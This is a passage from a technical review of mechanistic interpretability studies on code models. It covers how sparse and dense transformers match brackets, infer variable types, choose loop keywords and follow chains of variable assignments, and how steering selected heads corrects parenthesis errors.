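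These results are better evidence for the mechanism than the low task loss is. Many circuits could separate short flat lists from short nested ones, but a comment and a long row of numbers would cause opposite errors in few of them.

Gao and colleagues report that dense models of similar ability also make mistakes on long lists, though they give no figures. This suggests that the weakness doesn't come from sparse training. It doesn't show that the dense models average brackets with a single head, since other mechanisms could also get worse with length. Larger models may close brackets and parentheses in different ways.

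### Finding the type of a variable

In the third task, the model has to continue a variable's name with `.add` if the variable holds a set, or with `+=` if it holds a string. The following prompt is invented but has the same form as the study's:

```python
current = set()
for row in table:
    if row.total > limit:
        print(row.name)
current
```

In the other version, the first line is `current = ""`. The token `set()` shows the type but doesn't contain the name of the variable. The model connects the two with a pair of heads:

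1. A head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens. At `set()`, it copies the name `current` from the left side of the assignment, so that position now holds both the type and the name.
2. At the later `current`, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query and searches for a key with the same name. It finds `set()` and copies the type to the final position, where it favours `.add`.

As with an induction head, an earlier head first has to label the position, but here the label is the variable's name and the information copied later is the type of its value. The causal mask allows this because the name comes before the value, so the earlier head can copy the name to `set()`.

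The circuit has four query-key pairs and three value entries in the two heads, with 100 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues inferred the mechanism by inspecting this circuit and describe their account as rough. They report no test like the misleading comment, such as adding a second variable with a different type. The variable in this task is always called `current`. The evidence therefore covers one assignment and one name, and a chain of assignments would require further steps.

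Mean ablation has an advantage over activation patching here. A patching experiment would compare a prompt containing `set()` with one containing `""`. The variable name is the same in both, so patching would miss the nodes that carry it, just as the docstring experiments missed head 0.2. Mean ablation replaces a node's value with its average over all kinds of code, which removes the name, so pruning has to keep the nodes that match it.

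### Carrying an edit into a dense model

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights waste most of that speed. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to approach the efficiency of dense ones, so they also looked for a way to use a sparse model to study an existing dense model.

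The sparse model is trained together with a set of bridges. Before every attention layer and MLP layer, a bridge converts residual vectors from the dense model's format to the sparse model's, and vice versa. Training has two aims besides predicting code. The converted vectors should match the other model's actual vectors, and a hybrid run, which starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other, should give the same predictions as the dense model alone.

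A researcher can then edit one channel of the sparse model and transfer the edit. If $a$ is the channel's activation on the given prompt, $a'$ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and $g$ the direction in the dense model that the bridge assigns to the channel, the change to the dense model's vector is

$$\Delta h = \lambda\,(a' - a)\,g$$

The strength $\lambda$ ranges from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full difference). The calculation also corrects for the different scales of the two models.

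Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the quote task, they found a channel in the sparse model that holds the quote type. When they gave the dense model a double-quoted string and moved its vectors towards the single-quote value, its probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. In the other task, the model has to write a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. The sparse model has a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. Transferring an edit of this channel to the dense model made it more likely to write a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker than in the quote task.

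These interventions show that the dense model's output responds to the transferred directions. Training doesn't fully guarantee this, because the bridges learned to convert complete vectors from real code, while the edits change one channel at a time. The edits don't test how the information got into the vector, so a dense model could have a direction for the type of quote and still compute that type with entirely different neurons and heads. Gao and colleagues chose the two channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

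### Pruned circuits and the complete model

A small circuit may perform a task well without being what the full model uses. Gao and colleagues say their circuits would not pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation. To pass, performance must not drop when researchers replace the values of any supposedly irrelevant node with values from unrelated inputs, or when they swap any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing. The sparse models met the second requirement only on some tasks, partly because a signal's strength often matters as well as its presence. In the bracket circuit, for example, one channel has different levels for no list, a flat list and a nested list.

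In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the training and pruning with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. As in the original study, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, but the pruned circuits didn't always match the models they came from.

One experiment pruned a model for a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was a man's and "when" if it was a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. So a search over many nodes can assemble a behaviour that the original model doesn't have.

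In another task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned the model only on sentences where the two people were of opposite sexes. A circuit can then succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's sex, without using the first name. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced a circuit that failed almost completely on same-sex sentences.

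Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. For example, a head that attended specifically to the name in the original model attended equally to every token in the pruned one. The final rescaling may partly explain this. A pruned model has a smaller residual vector, so the rescaling enlarges whatever the remaining nodes write. When Drori held the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

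Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, so the results don't apply directly to the three Python circuits, but they do make the tests on the complete model more important. The complete model made new errors that the bracket circuit had predicted, and its signal for the quote type behaves as expected on ordinary code, but the account of variable types has no comparable support.

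### Describing one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task, so it doesn't show what the same weights do outside that task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead started from single weights in the MLP layers of four models and asked when each one matters.

They set one weight to zero, run the model on a large body of text, and find the positions where its predictions change most. A language model sees these positions with the surrounding tokens and writes short Python functions that might describe them, such as one that returns true if the token is `import` or `from`. To test a function $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true and measure how much of the damage this undoes:

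$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ is true. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, restoring the weight recovers 0.009 of the 0.010 increase in loss, so the recovery is 0.9. The same calculation for the positions where $f$ is false should give a recovery near zero. A weight passes if restoring it where its best function is true recovers at least 75% of the increase, restoring it at the other positions recovers at most 25%, and the function is true at no more than half of all positions.

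The last column of this table counts only weights whose functions also passed reliably on ten further samples of text:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

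The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's rate is about six times the other's. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. Changing the language model that writes the functions shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

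In this test, which did not start from a particular task, the two weights that feed the quote neurons in Gao and colleagues' circuit scored 0.99 and 0.98 out of 1. Both neurons also have other input weights, some of which scored close to zero. In a neuron that responds to numbers, different weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, a difference that a single label such as "detects digits" would have left out.

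A low score can mean that the description was too limited. One weight in the quote circuit lowers the probability of a closing quote while the string is still open. Functions that used only the current token scored at best −0.98, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Functions that could also use up to eight earlier tokens reached 0.83. An opening bracket or a variable's first assignment may be far more than eight tokens back, so this method could easily reject a weight that helps carry such information. Even a description with a perfect score identifies the positions where a weight matters without explaining what it contributes there.

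## Choosing closing parentheses and loop keywords in ordinary models

In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Samuel Miller, Daking Rai and Ziyu Yao looked for the parts of CodeLlama-7B that help it close parentheses. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by training Llama 2 further on code, and it has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. It was not trained to be easy to trace, unlike OpenAI's weight-sparse models, one of which computed the depth of a list by averaging over its brackets.

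Each of their 168 prompts has a comment and an unfinished line:

```python
#print a string 12
print(str(str(12
```

The next token should be `)))`. Without the comment, the model could reasonably add another digit instead. Miller, Rai and Yao compare the right token with one that has a parenthesis too few:

| Right token | Competing token | Prompts | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| `))` | `)` | 56 | 100% |
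| `)))` | `))` | 84 | 76.2% |
| `))))` | `)))` | 28 | 100% |

The lines open between 2 and 12 parentheses, and some already close a few. For example, `print(list(list(tuple([2]))` opens four and closes two, so the answer is `))`. The low score for `)))` probably comes from the longest lines. All the errors occurred with 9 to 11 opening parentheses, and no prompt for `))))` had more than eight.

### When the right token takes the lead

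The logit lens, which reads an intermediate vector as a prediction, first places `))` among its top ten tokens at layer 18 and ranks it first from layer 25 onwards. (These are medians over the prompts, with layers numbered from 0 to 31.) The tokens `)))` and `))))` rank first only in the last layers.

The lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so a token can outrank its competitor long before it ranks first. `))` starts to outrank `)` at about layer 18 when the line uses `list` or `set`, and also when it uses `str` with six parentheses open. The model may compute the number of parentheses even earlier, since the lens misses information that doesn't yet resemble a token.

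Both attention and MLP layers help separate the correct token from its competitor. For each of the three tokens, the five largest positive contributions include some from both kinds of layer, but attention contributes as much as the MLPs or more. The largest attention contributions come from layers 30 and 27 for `))`, layers 30 and 31 for `)))`, and layers 31 and 30 for `))))`. The largest negative contributions for `))` and `)))` come from MLPs. In the `str` prompts that need `))`, the attention heads in layer 30 favour `))`, while the MLP in the same layer favours `)`.

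### Two heads that read the same token

A few heads supply most of the attention layers' contribution. When the correct token is `))`, the two largest contributors are head 0 in layer 30 (L30H0) and head 24 in layer 27 (L27H24). L30H0 also favours the correct token when it is `)))` or `))))`, but L27H24 favours the wrong one in those cases.

The two heads nevertheless have similar attention patterns. In `print(str(str(str(str(1))`, the last two calls are closed, and L27H24 attends most to the second `str`, the innermost call still open. Miller, Rai and Yao conclude that both heads track how many parentheses the code has closed.

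The innermost open call is a useful place to read from because the number of calls up to and including it equals the number of parentheses still to close. In this line it is the third call from the left, so the answer is `)))`. If an earlier layer has written this number into the vector at that position, a later head only has to copy it to the final position. This would explain how L30H0 works, but the study didn't test whether the vector contains the number.

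L27H24 can read from the right place and still favour the wrong token because where a head reads doesn't determine what it writes. Its value and output matrices turn whatever is at the innermost open call into a vector that favours `))`, however many parentheses are missing. Miller, Rai and Yao call this "incorrect knowledge association". Suppose such a head always adds 0.2 to the logit of `)`, 1.0 to `))`, 0.6 to `)))` and 0.3 to `))))`:

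| Right token | Competing token | Head's contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| `))` | `)` | 1.0 − 0.2 = +0.8 |
| `)))` | `))` | 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 |
| `))))` | `)))` | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 |

These invented numbers have the same signs as the study's results. A researcher who examined only the `))` prompts would have mistaken this head for a reliable counter.

The findings above all come from the lens, direct logit attribution and attention maps. Miller, Rai and Yao didn't remove or patch either head, but they suggested suppressing L27H24 as future work.

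### Scoring every component

Rai and colleagues extended the analysis to seven models: four sizes of GPT-2, Llama 2-7B, CodeLlama-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They used one template, with one to four parentheses to close and a random three-digit number. The prompt for `)))`, for instance, is

```python
#print the string 454
print(str(str(454
```

Rai and colleagues scored every attention head, and every MLP neuron whose output strongly raises or lowers the logit of one of the four parenthesis tokens. A component is correct on a prompt if its output at the final position gives the right token a higher logit than the other three. They call a component sound if it is correct on at least 70% of the prompts for each of two or more tokens, and faulty otherwise. A head that always prefers `))` scores 100% on the prompts for `))` and 0% on the rest, so it counts as faulty.

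| Model | Correct on `)))` | Correct on `))))` | Heads accurate for one token | Heads accurate for several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 |
| Llama 2-7B | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 |

All seven models closed one or two parentheses almost perfectly. Only one head in any of them, L30H0 in CodeLlama, was accurate for all four tokens. It was correct on nearly 100% of prompts, compared with an average of 96% for the whole model. In Llama 2, the head in the same place was accurate only for `))` and `)))`, so training on code may have extended an ability that Llama 2 already had.

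GPT-2 XL is the clearest example of a model failing even though some of its heads favour the right token. It never wrote `)))` when it should have, although one head was accurate for `)`, `))` and `)))`. It also never got `))))` right, although more than a dozen other heads were accurate for it.

The template doesn't show what a sound head responds to. Each extra parenthesis adds `str(` to the line, so the prompt's length almost determines the answer. A head could pass by responding to position in the text, without counting parentheses. This is less likely for L30H0, because it also contributed positively in the earlier study, where lines of different lengths needed the same token.

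### Why one neuron can't choose between four tokens

Single neurons did much worse than heads. In CodeLlama, 852 neurons were accurate for one token, six for two, and none for more.

The architecture explains this limit. A neuron adds the same vector $v$ to the residual stream every time, multiplied by an activation $m$ that depends on the input. Leaving aside the final rescaling, its contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

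$$m\,\big(v \cdot W_U[t]\big)$$

The part in brackets is fixed, so the neuron ranks the four tokens in one order when $m$ is positive and in the reverse order when $m$ is negative. So only two of the four tokens can ever rank first.

Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama promotes different tokens depending on the sign of its activation. Its vector points strongly towards `)))` and `))))` and away from `)`. When the correct answer is `)`, its activation averages −1.04, which raises the score of `)`. When the correct answer is `))))`, its activation averages 1.29, which raises the score of `))))` but also that of `)))`, a wrong answer. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion.

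Attention heads also promote tokens. The researchers counted a token as promoted if a component gave it at least half of that component's highest logit. For example, a head that adds 3.0 to `)))`, its highest logit, and 2.0 to `))))` promotes both. By this measure, some heads and neurons promoted the right token nearly every time it was needed, but each also promoted that token in places where it was wrong.

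### How a model with good heads gets it wrong

The logits are sums, so a few reliable heads can lose to many unreliable components. Suppose the right token is `))))`, three sound heads each add 0.5 to its lead over `)))`, and thirty other components each subtract 0.06:

$$3 \times 0.5 - 30 \times 0.06 = 1.5 - 1.8 = -0.3$$

The model then writes `)))`. Making the sound heads 1.4 times as strong changes the result to $2.1 - 1.8 = +0.3$, and the model writes `))))`. (This ignores the effect of the three heads on later layers.)

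Rai and colleagues' method, RASteer, makes this kind of change. It ranks the components by the number of tokens for which they are accurate, breaking ties by an F-score based on which tokens they promote. It then multiplies the outputs of the highest-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on separate examples. The same components get the same factor at every position, whichever token is correct.

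Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL from 0% to about 100% on both `)))` and `))))`, though five were enough for `)))`. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on all four tokens, except GPT-2 Small on `))))`, an exception the researchers could not explain. Strengthening neurons had much less effect, and strengthening 60 of them did not improve GPT-2 XL on `)))`.

A general preference for longer tokens can't explain this, because it would have helped with `))))` but caused errors on `)` and `))`, where performance stayed nearly perfect. The heads must therefore respond to something that differs between the prompts. But the test prompts don't show what it is, because they used the same template as the prompts used to choose the heads, with different numbers. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic prompts may have exaggerated the benefit.

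The experiment also directly supports only half of their explanation. Strengthening the sound heads can correct the errors, which shows that the model had useful information it wasn't fully using. Showing that the faulty components cause the errors would require weakening them while leaving the sound heads unchanged.

### Effects on other tasks

To check for side effects, Rai and colleagues strengthened the top 20 heads and ran the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems:

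| Model | Before | After | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 30.48% | 29.87% | −1 |
| Llama 2-7B | 11.58% | 17.07% | +9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.36% | 10.97% | +1 |

A change of one problem is too small to matter. Llama 2's gain of nine problems is more interesting, though the score doesn't show whether the model made fewer bracket errors or improved in some other way. With up to 60 heads strengthened, CodeLlama and Pythia scored 1 to 1.5 points lower than they did unmodified.

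Rai and colleagues also applied the method to arithmetic, choosing new heads for prompts such as a sum followed by an equals sign. Pythia's accuracy at multiplication rose from 14.41% to 34.66%. Llama 3-8B improved by 6 points on multiplication and by 2 points or less on the other operations, and GPT-2 XL still got every addition wrong. The method therefore has some use beyond parentheses, but its near-perfect results there did not extend to arithmetic.

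### Important heads that are bad to strengthen

For comparison, Rai and colleagues chose heads by activation patching. They replaced each head's activations in a normal run with those from a prompt that needed a different number of parentheses, then ranked the heads by how much damage this caused. Strengthening the highest-ranked heads worked about as well as RASteer in the models with over a billion parameters, but it failed on `))))` in the three smaller GPT-2 models.

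Patching also finds heads that act at earlier positions and pass information on, and strengthening these heads can reduce accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening RASteer's top ten heads gave about 100% accuracy on `))))`. Adding five heads that patching had found at earlier positions reduced this to 4%, and adding ten reduced it to almost zero. A head that is necessary at its normal strength can be harmful at a higher one, because later layers may work properly only when its signal stays within a certain range.

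Even when both methods work, they can select different heads. In Pythia, each method found a group of four heads that raised accuracy on `))))` to about 100%, and the two groups had no heads in common. So neither group can be the only part of the model with useful information about the number of parentheses.

### `break` and `continue`

Inside a Python loop, `break` ends the loop and `continue` skips to the next round. Python allows either one in the same places, so the grammar can't decide between them as it decides between `)` and `))`. The model has to judge what the loop is for. In this invented example, a search ends when it finds the row it wants:

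```python
for row in table:
    if row.id == wanted:
        result = row
        break
```

If the condition were `row.id is None`, with no result to save, `continue` would be more likely.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines how Gemma-2 2B chooses loop keywords. The researchers used direct logit attribution to rank the attention heads by how much they contribute to the keyword, then patched the top five together on 100 randomly paired prompts. For `break`, this recovered 25.4% of the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs (95% confidence interval 15.3% to 34.1%). For `continue`, the recovery was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

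The five heads for `break` evidently matter, but they recover only 25.4% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If the logit difference were 2.0 in the clean run and −2.0 in the corrupted one, that recovery would bring it to about −1.0, and the model would still choose the wrong keyword.

The small change in the logit difference for `continue` came mainly from the logit of `break`. The researchers conclude that the heads affect the prediction without directly selecting the keyword, and that the model uses different mechanisms for the two words. But a result near zero is weak evidence for a different mechanism, because the heads that matter for `continue` may rank below the top five.

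A head can rank high in direct attribution and still have no effect when patched, because patching measures only what differs between the two runs. For example, a head that favours `continue` by 1.0 in every loop gets a direct attribution score of 1.0, but swapping its output between two loops changes nothing. The same could be true of L27H24 in CodeLlama. It favours `))` whatever the correct answer is, so it would score well on a prompt that needs `))`, but patching in its output from a prompt that needs `)))` might have little effect.

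### Finding the cause and fixing the error

Whether to close a parenthesis sometimes depends on facts about a software library. Python's `wait_for` function accepted a `loop` parameter until a later release removed it. A model trained on older code still adds the parameter, so it writes a comma where the call should now close with `)`. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such errors in Python and Rust by changing the output vectors of selected MLP neurons in three code models.

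They compared the neurons that attribution identifies as responsible for an error with those best able to carry a correction. The two top groups had an overlap of only 0.15 to 0.20, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both groups. If the groups are the same size, they share between a quarter and a third of their neurons.

Gu and colleagues then selected neurons by how much each neuron contributes to the logit difference between the correct token and the token the model prefers. Selecting neurons this way gave significantly better repairs than gradient methods in three of six combinations of model and benchmark, and similar repairs in the other three. The complete repair method raised the average share of solved tasks from 20.1% to 66.7%.

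RASteer also selects components by what they write directly to the logits, and it corrects errors well. Direct attribution therefore seems useful for deciding where to intervene, even when it does not reliably identify what caused the error. A researcher can strengthen a head that already writes in a useful direction, whether or not it contributed to the mistake.

### One algorithm or many partial ones

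Rai and colleagues argue that a model has many separate mechanisms for closing parentheses, most of them reliable only for some inputs. Very small models trained only on brackets can be much simpler. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer on sequences with 20 to 40 types of bracket. At each closing bracket, the head in the second layer gave at least 98% of its attention to the bracket that had to be closed.

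Blocking that one link reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points in the harder versions of the task, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4. A probe could also recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions it used had no effect on accuracy in those versions. These models don't need the depth for their answer, because finding the innermost open bracket is enough to identify its type. (The directions do seem to help the head find that bracket.)

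L30H0 in CodeLlama attends to a similar place, the innermost open call. But the brackets here are all the same type, and the model has to choose how many to write, so finding the right place isn't enough. Neither study of CodeLlama reports blocking this link, a test that would show how much the prediction depends on it.

Even small models may use more than one route to match brackets. *SMolLM* (2026) tests two small models that write molecules as strings of text, in which brackets also have to match. In the larger one, switching off one attention head on its first pass increased bracket errors by 23 points and left other kinds of error unchanged. In the smaller one, the average increase was 10 points, and the head responsible differed between training runs.

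A mechanism can also have many parts that belong to one computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into small components and traces how the model continues `< u , v` with `>`. The resulting graph has 158 components, and attention in three layers carries information from the `<` to the `v`. In one experiment, the model shifted probability from `>` to other closing symbols such as `)`. It still seemed to represent that a bracket was open, but not which kind. This suggests that separate components may carry separate facts within the same computation.

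The same could be true of CodeLlama. Rai and colleagues examined only what components write to the final position, at the end of the computation. In that analysis, L30H0 appears to be a sound mechanism and L27H24 a faulty one, although both may read the same number from the same token. The results show that many components favour different answers, but not whether each component has its own way of counting. One could test this by changing the vector at the innermost open call and checking which heads change their output.

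The circuits found by patching give some evidence against a single mechanism for all four tokens. Each circuit included every MLP layer, with attention heads added in order of importance until the circuit recovered at least 90% of the effect on the right token's logit. With each head counted separately at each position, CodeLlama needed 31 heads for `)`, 23 for `))`, 5 for `)))` and 152 for `))))`. GPT-2 Small needed one for `))` and 1,264 for `)))`. A single important head far down the ranking can inflate these numbers, so the exact sizes mean little. But a model that just counted the open parentheses and looked up the matching token probably wouldn't need one head for two parentheses and over a thousand for three.

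## Following a variable through assignments and updates

The value of a variable can depend on several earlier lines. After `a=7`, `b=a` and `c=b`, the value of `c` is 7, although the line that defines `c` contains no number. Computer scientists call the link between a variable and its value a binding, and they call following these links to the value dereferencing. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer to dereference variables and traced how the number reached the answer. The circuit for sets and strings in OpenAI's weight-sparse model had to follow only one assignment.

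### Programs made only of assignments

Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 assign a digit or another variable to a variable, and the last asks for one variable's value. This shortened example has a chain of three assignments, or three hops:

```
d=3
e=d
a=7
b=a
f=a
c=b
#c:
```

The next token should be `7`. The lines outside the chain are distractors. `d=3` and `e=d` form a separate chain, and `f=a` branches off the relevant chain. Every character is a token, including the line break, so each assignment has four tokens.

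The first line always assigns a digit, because there is no earlier variable. Each later line assigns a digit 30% of the time and an earlier variable 70% of the time. When a line extends a chain, the chance of choosing a given chain is proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three assignments is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because their early experiments, with shorter chains and fewer distractors, allowed shortcuts such as picking the number that belongs to the longest chain. They also balanced the data so that one, two, three and four hops are equally common.

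The model has 37.8 million parameters, with 12 layers of eight attention heads and a residual stream of 512 numbers. It learned only from 450,000 programs, and was right more than 99.9% of the time on 49,000 new ones. Memorising pairs of letters and digits can't explain this accuracy, because a second model did about as well when its training data left out 10% of the combinations.

### Changing the number at the start of the chain

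To find the route, Wu and colleagues patched residual vectors from a run with `a=2` into a run of the original program, one position and layer at a time. The success rate is the share of test programs in which the model then outputs the new number, here 2.

The position has to be chosen separately for each program. The last letter of `b=a` is token 15 if the assignment is on line 4 and token 43 if it is on line 11. A swap at token 15 in every program would fall on the chain in some and on a distractor in others, so the average would mean little. Wu and colleagues therefore selected positions by their place in the chain: the digit, the right-hand side of the next assignment, and so on, up to the queried variable and the colon. They used right-hand sides because the causal mask prevents the vector at `b` in `b=a` from containing anything about the `a` that follows, which makes the right-hand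 side the first position that can combine both names.

They also patched the outputs of single heads. Together, the two kinds of swap suggest this route for the example, where 8.3 stands for head 3 of layer 8:

| Where the 7 is | When | Main heads that move it on |
|---|---|---|
| `7` in `a=7` | entering layer 6 | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
| `a` in `b=a` | entering layers 7 and 8 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
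| `b` in `c=b` | entering layers 8 and 9 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| `c` in `#c:` | entering layer 10 | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |
| `:` | after layer 11 | |

Heads 6.5 and 7.7 resolve the first link by copying the 7 to the end of `b=a`, which then holds the value of `b`. The next heads copy it to the end of `c=b` and to the `c` in the query, and the last three copy it to the colon, where the model predicts the answer. Head 8.3 takes part in two of these steps, which suggests that the number has a similar form at each position, so one head can copy it along different links.

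The model has to work forwards through the program, whereas a person might start at the query and work backwards. The vectors on line 4 can't depend on a question asked on line 17, so the model computes the same thing at the end of `b=a` whatever the query is.

### Links that the swaps don't explain

The evidence is weaker for longer chains. Swaps had less effect at the third and fourth assignments. In four-hop programs, the signal disappeared after the second assignment, although the model still answered correctly. The third row of the table is therefore less certain than the second.

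One possible explanation is that the model also copies names. If a head copied the name `a` from the end of `b=a` to the end of `c=b`, that position could fetch the 7 directly from `a=7`. The swaps wouldn't reveal this step, because both versions of the program have the same names and differ only in the number.

A mechanism like this may also explain how the model handles chains longer than any in its training data. It remained accurate on chains of up to 13 hops, provided the answer wasn't on the first two lines. A number that moves one link per layer, starting at layer 6, can't cover 13 links in a 12-layer model. If each step doubled the number of links a position could skip, four steps would cover 16. The accuracy on longer chains supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the model learned a general method, but the route they traced can't be the whole method.

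### Names and numbers in different directions

A later head can find the value of `a` only if the vector at the `7` in `a=7` records both the number and the name on the left. Wu and colleagues looked for both in vectors from the right-hand sides of assignments. They reduced these vectors to their 256 main directions and trained two classifiers to use as few directions as possible. One identified the number from 10 directions, and the other identified the name from 26.

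Swapping only these parts of the vectors between paired programs had the intended effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names, so the model does use these directions.

*Assign and Add* (2026) describes a similar method in a transformer that looks up two variables and adds their values. In the first layer, each constant attends to the variable just before it, and the equals sign attends to the names of the two variables to be added. The second layer matches those names with the labelled constants and passes the values to an MLP, which computes the sum.

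Pretrained language models may use a different kind of label. Wu and colleagues review earlier research which found that models in the Pythia and LLaMA families attach matching "binding ID" vectors to an entity and its attribute, so neither has to contain the other's name. Another study found that nine attention heads and one MLP in LLaMA-13B retrieve variable values for several arithmetic tasks.

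Wu and colleagues also tested whether their model keeps a table of all current values, as a Python interpreter does. They trained linear probes to read the value of every variable from the vector at each line break. At the best layer, the probes read the correct value for 31% of assigned variables and got the whole table right 9% of the time. They conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs.

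The first half of that conclusion, that no single vector holds the whole table, fits the probe results. The second half is hard to reconcile with the causal mask, because the last line determines which bindings are needed and earlier positions can't attend to it. The model more likely spreads the table out, storing each binding at the end of its own line, where a probe at the line break may miss it.

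### Guessing, a shortcut and a general method

Wu and colleagues saved the model at many points in training. Its accuracy rose in two jumps:

| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–800 | about 12% | Guesses a digit |
| 2 | 1,200–14,000 | rises to 56% | Favours the digits on the first two lines |
| 3 | 34,000–105,400 | rises to over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

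The second jump starts at about step 14,000. Five more training runs, each with different random starting weights, went through the same three phases at similar times.

In the first phase, the model has learned only that the answer is a digit. In the second, it mostly gives the number on line 1, or the number on line 2 if there is one. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Accuracy was over 90% when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. One-hop programs improved more slowly in this phase because their answer can be on any line.

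Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose a reason why models learn such links late and abruptly. Let $s$ be the score that a head gives to the token it should read, $A$ the resulting attention weight, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The training signal for the score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = A\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} - \sum_k A_k \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_k}\right)$$

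where $k$ runs over all positions. Because of the factor $A$, a token that gets almost no attention also gets almost no training signal. If a head has learned to attend to an equals sign, and the right variable scores 5 lower, the variable's weight is about 0.7%. The score then hardly changes until the head's preference for the equals sign weakens.

In a small transformer trained on synthetic code, Zhao and Du saw attention move from punctuation to variables as accuracy rose. This fits their explanation, but the timing alone doesn't show which change caused the other. Attention to punctuation also doesn't fully explain the plateau in Wu and colleagues' model, because that model had a shortcut that gave the right answer more than half the time.

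### The shortcut in the trained model

The model keeps using the line 1 shortcut after it learns to follow chains, but the line 2 shortcut fades after the early part of training. When the answer is on line 1, a swap at the colon just after layer 1 changes the model's answer in over 80% of programs throughout training. So in these programs the number goes straight to the colon, before the heads in layers 6 to 9 move anything along the chain. If `a=7` were the first line of the example, the table above would no longer describe its route. The shortcut is clearest in programs with two to four hops. In one-hop programs with the answer on line 1, the model seems to use both routes.

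Wu and colleagues conclude that the general method was built on top of the shortcut and overrides it when necessary. It is unclear what triggers the override. A swap at the colon changes only the shortcut's copy of the number, so the general method could still find the original on line 1, but the model usually outputs the swapped number. In programs with the answer further down, the model's output follows the general method instead. Since neither route is always stronger, the model seems to detect whether the chain starts on line 1.

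The shortcut also fails at some program lengths. Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. This failure didn't show up in the near-perfect score on ordinary test programs, because those programs all have the length on which the shortcut works.

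### Variables defined by how they change

No line in these programs does any arithmetic. In ordinary code, a variable often matters because of how its value changes, as in this loop:

```python
total = 0
for order in orders:
    total += order.price
```

Here `total` is an accumulator. If the last line were `total = order.price`, `total` would hold the most recent price, and with `total = max(total, order.price)` it would hold the highest. Jorma Sajaniemi, who studied the psychology of programming, called such patterns variable roles and distinguished eleven of them. He called an accumulator a "gatherer" and a variable that advances predictably, such as a loop counter, a "stepper".

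In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the activations of five language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters contain information about these roles. They wrote rules that label variables by analysing a program without running it, and applied them to 126,926 files in five programming languages. A human annotator checked 660 variables, chosen to include rare roles, and agreed with 86% of the roles that the rules assigned, but the rules missed about a third of the roles that the annotator saw.

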